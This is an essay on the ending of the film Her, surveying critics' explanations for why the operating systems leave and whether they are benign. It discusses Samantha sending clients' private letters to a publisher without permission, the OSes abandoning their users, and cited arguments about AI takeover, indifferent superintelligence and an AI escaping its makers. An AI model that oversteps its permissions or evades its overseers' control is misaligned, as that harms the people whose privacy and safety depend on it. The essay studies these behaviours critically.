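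In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". He credits these entities with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether they have real minds. Beckmann and Butlin describe him as holding that a thread can survive even if the company switches models halfway through a conversation. They also report Jonathan Birch's opposing view that the lasting companion is an illusion, with little more than the transcript connecting one step of a conversation to the next.

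Beckmann and Butlin think he underestimates the connection. A model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores internal results for each one to use later. By their count, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier text when it processes the 101st token (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier tokens). They conclude that the model as it runs in a single conversation is a strong candidate for the individual. They also take seriously the possibility that the individual is a persona, a stable character that the model adopts.

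All 64,000 of those links stay inside one conversation. A chatbot can't tell by looking inward what it is saying to other users, so it couldn't answer Theodore's question the way Samantha seems to. If Chalmers is right, the thread itself is talking to nobody else. That kind of exclusivity probably wouldn't have comforted Theodore, because anyone could open another thread and meet much the same character.

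## Why the operating systems leave, and whether they are benign or indifferent

After the quarrel on the subway steps, Theodore calls Samantha from work to ask how she is. She isn't sure how to answer and suggests they talk when he gets home. He tells her they don't need to have a heavy talk, but she has already made up her mind.

### The farewell

That afternoon, in the screenplay, Samantha says there are things she wants to tell him, and Theodore says he doesn't want her to tell him anything. She asks him to lie down with her. When he asks if she is leaving him, she answers, "We're all leaving," and explains that she means all the OSes. He asks why, but she only asks whether he can feel her with him, so he asks why again.

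This time she compares her life with him to a book she deeply loves. She is reading it slowly now, and the spaces between the words are "almost infinite". She can still feel him and the words of their story, but she finds herself in those spaces, in a place "not of the physical world" that holds everything else she hadn't known existed. "As much as I want to," she says, "I can't live in your book anymore." She says she can't easily explain where she is going, but tells him to come and find her if he ever gets there.

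If Samantha's mind runs a million times faster than Theodore's, a one-second pause lasts about eleven and a half days for her, and a ten-minute conversation lasts 19 years. The script gives some support for a figure of that size. She read the book of baby names in two hundredths of a second, and a person who needed five and a half hours for it would be about a million times slower. In his review, the science fiction writer John Varley guessed that she must wait "the equivalent of a million years" between remarks, which would make her about ten trillion times faster than Theodore if each pause lasted three seconds.

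But speed can't be the whole explanation. If Samantha could read that fast on her first day, the gaps in Theodore's speech may already have been enormous, and she didn't seem to mind. She has probably sped up since, but she also uses the gaps differently. She used to fill them with advice columns and physics, then with Alan Watts and thousands of others, and now she has found a place in them where she wants to live.

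### Why not stay a little?

Even granting how fast Samantha grows, Kurzweil finds that the ending "still does not track". He argues that as the OSes grew, their human relationships would take up an ever smaller share of their minds, so Samantha could support hers with "a trivial portion of her capacity". He adds that Theodore still needs the assistant and therapist she was at the start. Her departure makes for a satisfying film because it frees Theodore to pursue a "real girl", but Kurzweil doesn't find her explanation for leaving convincing.

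Samantha partly explains why she leaves. She says that she can't live in Theodore's book, and he had already reacted badly to learning that he was getting only a share of her. She talks to nobody else during the farewell, so if she really runs a million times faster than he does, each one-second pause lasts more than eleven days for her, and she waits through it for his sake. She can do this for an afternoon, but doing it for the rest of his life would mean giving up everything else.

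But this answer only works for lovers. Amy and Ellie were friends who laughed at a video game together, and Amy never needed Ellie to herself. A tiny part of Ellie would probably have been enough for her. Even Theodore might have settled for less than all of Samantha if she had offered it. Samantha says she can't live with him any more, but she never explains why she couldn't visit.

### Outgrown, freed, enlightened or out of reach

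Evans thinks Samantha has simply outgrown Theodore. In Grantland, she writes that Samantha "can no more love Theodore than a human woman could love an ant." This contradicts most of what Samantha says in the scene, and Evans soon softens it. She allows that a woman can love an ant as a goddess can love mankind, but says that love is rooted in pity or, at best, benevolence. That might end a romance, but it wouldn't require the operating systems to leave.

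Evans also suggests that intelligence brings a responsibility toward the weak, and hopes that real AIs will slip away before people begin to worship them. On this view, leaving is a kindness. Samantha never says so, but Theodore was already alarmingly dependent on her, having panicked and run through the streets when she was briefly offline.

Evans also suggests that such an intelligent being couldn't be satisfied by "a life of servitude". The critic Abigail Nussbaum was uneasy about the romance because Samantha is Theodore's property, with a personality made to suit him. She preferred the last third of the film, which she saw as the story of a new form of life discovering itself. Samantha never complains about her work, OSes could already refuse their users' advances, and the company that sold them doesn't try to keep them, so their collective departure only slightly resembles a strike.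 When Samantha asks Theodore to let her go, she is asking him as her boyfriend, and he has no way to stop her.

Barker reads the departure as enlightenment. The human characters live in samsara, the Buddhist cycle of death and rebirth, and Samantha leaves for nirvana, the release from it. He interprets the words in the book she describes as the concepts that make up ordinary reality, and the spaces as the absolute reality behind them. Specks of dust float across the screen as she speaks, and he sees them as an image of the self dissolving. This reading fits the language of her speech better than any other, and Watts has prepared the audience for it. It fits her feelings less well, because someone who had let go of all attachments would be unlikely to promise Theodore that nothing would ever pull them apart if he found her. Barker also says that, as far as he knows, Jonze has never spoken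 publicly about a personal interest in Buddhism.

Buddhists have long debated a version of Kurzweil's question. Barker mentions the puzzle of why the Buddha left the world when he could have stayed to guide everyone else to enlightenment. Buddhist traditions also differ over whether people should aim to become arhats, who achieve their own liberation, or bodhisattvas, who work for the liberation of all beings. Samantha's departure resembles the arhat's path, though Kurzweil would have preferred her to act like a bodhisattva.

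Paula Murphy, of Dublin City University, has a more literal explanation, that people and machines need matter to communicate. In her account, Samantha never had a body but did have computers and cables, and contact ends because the OSes have moved beyond matter. This would answer Kurzweil completely, because if Samantha had no way to reach Theodore, it would make no difference how little of her mind he needed. But she has already installed the upgrade when she calls him on the subway steps, and they talk twice more after that, so Murphy's explanation works only if the OSes later take a further step that cuts them off.

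The Washington Free Beacon's *'Her' Review* offers the simplest reading, that AI is "just going to leave us, like everyone else we've ever loved". This is probably closest to what Jonze had in mind, since he has often called *Her* a relationship movie. It also makes Kurzweil's objection less puzzling, because many people could easily spare an hour a week for a former partner but few do.

### Could Theodore follow her?

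Samantha may invite Theodore to come and find her only to be kind. But Kurzweil thinks people will keep up with AIs by merging with them. He points out that some people with Parkinson's disease already have implants connected to their brains. Most computers are still outside the body, but he considers that distinction arbitrary. In *A Man And His Machine, Finding Out What Love Is*, the critic David Edelstein guesses that Jonze yearns "on some level" for a Singularity in which machines expand human minds. Nobody in the film tries to merge with an AI, though, and the technology closest to Theodore's body is an earpiece.

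The philosopher Susan Schneider (2014), in *The Philosophy of 'Her'*, asks whether Theodore could follow by uploading his mind. She first considers the view that only biological creatures can be conscious. If this is right, she writes, few humans would want to join Samantha, because they would lose their consciousness by uploading. Keith Wiley, in *Response to Susan Schneider's The Philosophy of 'Her'* (2014), objects that only a survey could show what the public wants, but he overlooks that her claim is conditional on that view.

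Schneider's main argument is that humans can upload only copies of themselves. Ordinary objects follow a continuous path through space and time, but an upload would send only a description of Theodore's brain to a computer. Someone could then download that description to five other computers. In a passage that Big Think quotes, she asks which of the five would be the real Theodore. Since people don't usually occupy several places at once, she thinks it far more likely that none of them would be.

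Wiley replies that a mind is a pattern of information, so it needn't follow a path through space as an object does. In his example, someone copies a half-finished chess game onto two new boards and clears the first, and both new games have an equal claim to be the old one. If the first board stays in play, its game has no better claim than the copies. Wiley argues that, likewise, if Theodore survived being scanned, he and his upload would both be Theodore. One would be right to feel that the procedure had worked, and the other would be right to feel that it had failed.

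This is a good reply to the idea that having several copies proves none of them is Theodore, but it would be less comforting to him. A chess game can continue on any board, but Theodore wants to see Samantha again, and after the scan one Theodore would still be sitting on the roof with Amy. The other would be on a computer, as Samantha was when he installed her, and would not yet have reached the place she left for.

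Schneider thinks it could be worth making a copy of oneself, for example if a dying person wants to leave one to talk to their children. Samantha could have left Theodore a copy of herself for a similar reason, but neither of them mentions this.

### How benign are they?

A benign AI wishes humans well and does them no harm. Samantha clearly wishes Theodore well. Popular Science praised her compassion and the AIs' "complete disinterest in conquering us", but it also described them as intellectuals far too busy with discourse and theory to consider enslaving anyone. That is a form of indifference, and it protects people only while the AIs stay busy.

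*The singularity paradox* (Coyne, 2014) gives a much darker account, in which the OSes lure lonely people into "an empathy trap", feed on their experience and meld into a single mind that takes over the universe. Coyne admits that he chooses to read the film this way. The OSes do learn a lot from people, but Samantha still calls herself "I" at the end and says she is leaving. If she had only been using Theodore, she would have had little reason to spend her last afternoon comforting him.

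It is harder to say that Samantha does no harm. On her first day, she asks before looking through Theodore's hard drive. Months later, she sends his letters to a publisher in his name without asking. Theodore is thrilled when he finds out and calls her "a good one", so she judged his wishes correctly.

But the letters aren't only Theodore's. He wrote them for clients, about their marriages and children, using details such as one woman's crooked little tooth. The publisher has already shown them to his wife. Theodore himself told Paul that they were "just other people's letters", yet nobody in the script asks those people for permission. Theodore can forgive Samantha for using his name, but he has no right to waive his clients' privacy for them. It is a small wrong, and a well-meaning human girlfriend might have done the same. A far more powerful AI with the same habit of deciding what is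 good for people would be more worrying, even if it were kind.

The departure also hurts people. Amy is awake and upset at dawn after losing Ellie. People leave each other every day without malice, but not all at once, and other owners presumably lost their companions at about the same time as Amy.

Samantha isn't indifferent, in the sense of giving human interests no weight. She says she wants to stay, and she takes some care over her goodbye. "Indifferent" better describes the OSes' collective choice to leave. Jonze doesn't show how they made it, but apparently they all go, even though some had human friends or lovers. Unless something forced them to go, those ties mattered very little to them compared with whatever they had found.

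### One-dollar nukes

The OSes can leave without causing a disaster partly because they have changed the film's world so little. In *Her Isn't Realistic*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compares the film to a version of *Titanic* in which the hole in the ship makes passengers walk a different way and lets in some fresh air. Theodore pays little for an AI far more powerful than most human minds, then uses it mainly to chat. He and his friends keep their well-paid jobs. Hanson says this is like a story in which children can buy nuclear weapons for a dollar at drug stores, a few of them blast out a fun cave, and then everyone's bombs get misplaced.

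Hanson is right about the jobs, since Theodore's employer would hardly keep paying rows of people to write letters once it could buy software that did the work. The OSes have only been on sale for months, which might explain a small effect on jobs, but not the absence of one. Hanson is less fair when he says that they "refuse to leave copies", since nobody in the script asks them to leave any.

His criticism is also relevant to harm, because if the OSes had been running hospitals and power grids, their sudden departure could have killed people, however tenderly they said goodbye.

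### If the OSes had still needed matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity without ill will. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is truly indifferent to people. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Whatever such an AI's goals were, it could pursue them better with more energy and matter. It might burn living things for fuel, or surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave the Earth to freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of humans before they built a rival.

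In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system is not enough reason for superintelligences to leave the Earth alone, as some people hope. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, but a superintelligence would still have to give up that light to spare us. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he won't send you $77 just because he can afford it, unless he also wants to.

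Kurzweil's point that Samantha could keep Theodore company with a "trivial portion" of her mind is likewise a reason for her to stay only if she cares about him. She says she does, so it is fair to ask why she doesn't set aside a little of her mind for him.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, argued that an AI might spare humanity even if it cared only slightly about human survival, because he guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by only a billionth or a trillionth. He thought an AI could plausibly come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. Still, he thought an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of causing billions of deaths, with conflict between AIs a likelier cause than indifference.

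Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of their book's online supplement, they say AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. In another part, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that an AI that did want to preserve humans would probably want to change them in some ways. Samantha wishes she could help Theodore let go of his fear, but she tries to change him only by talking to him.

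The film avoids a conflict over resources by letting the OSes run without matter. They no longer need sunlight or atoms, so they can pursue any goal without taking anything from humans. If they still ran on computers, they would need electricity and space for the machines, and they would have to decide how much of the Earth to leave for people. Varley imagined that version, with AIs that take about ten seconds to decide their makers are "pathetic meat machines" and another five to start shaping the world for themselves, and he was glad that Jonze didn't film it.

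Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, seem to have written very little about *Her* by name. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares mentions it in these essays, but Yudkowsky gives an example close to its ending. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another one. Murphy points out that the name of the film's product, OS One, suggests an OS Two. After losing every copy of the first version, the film's company would have a strong incentive to make sure the second one couldn't leave.
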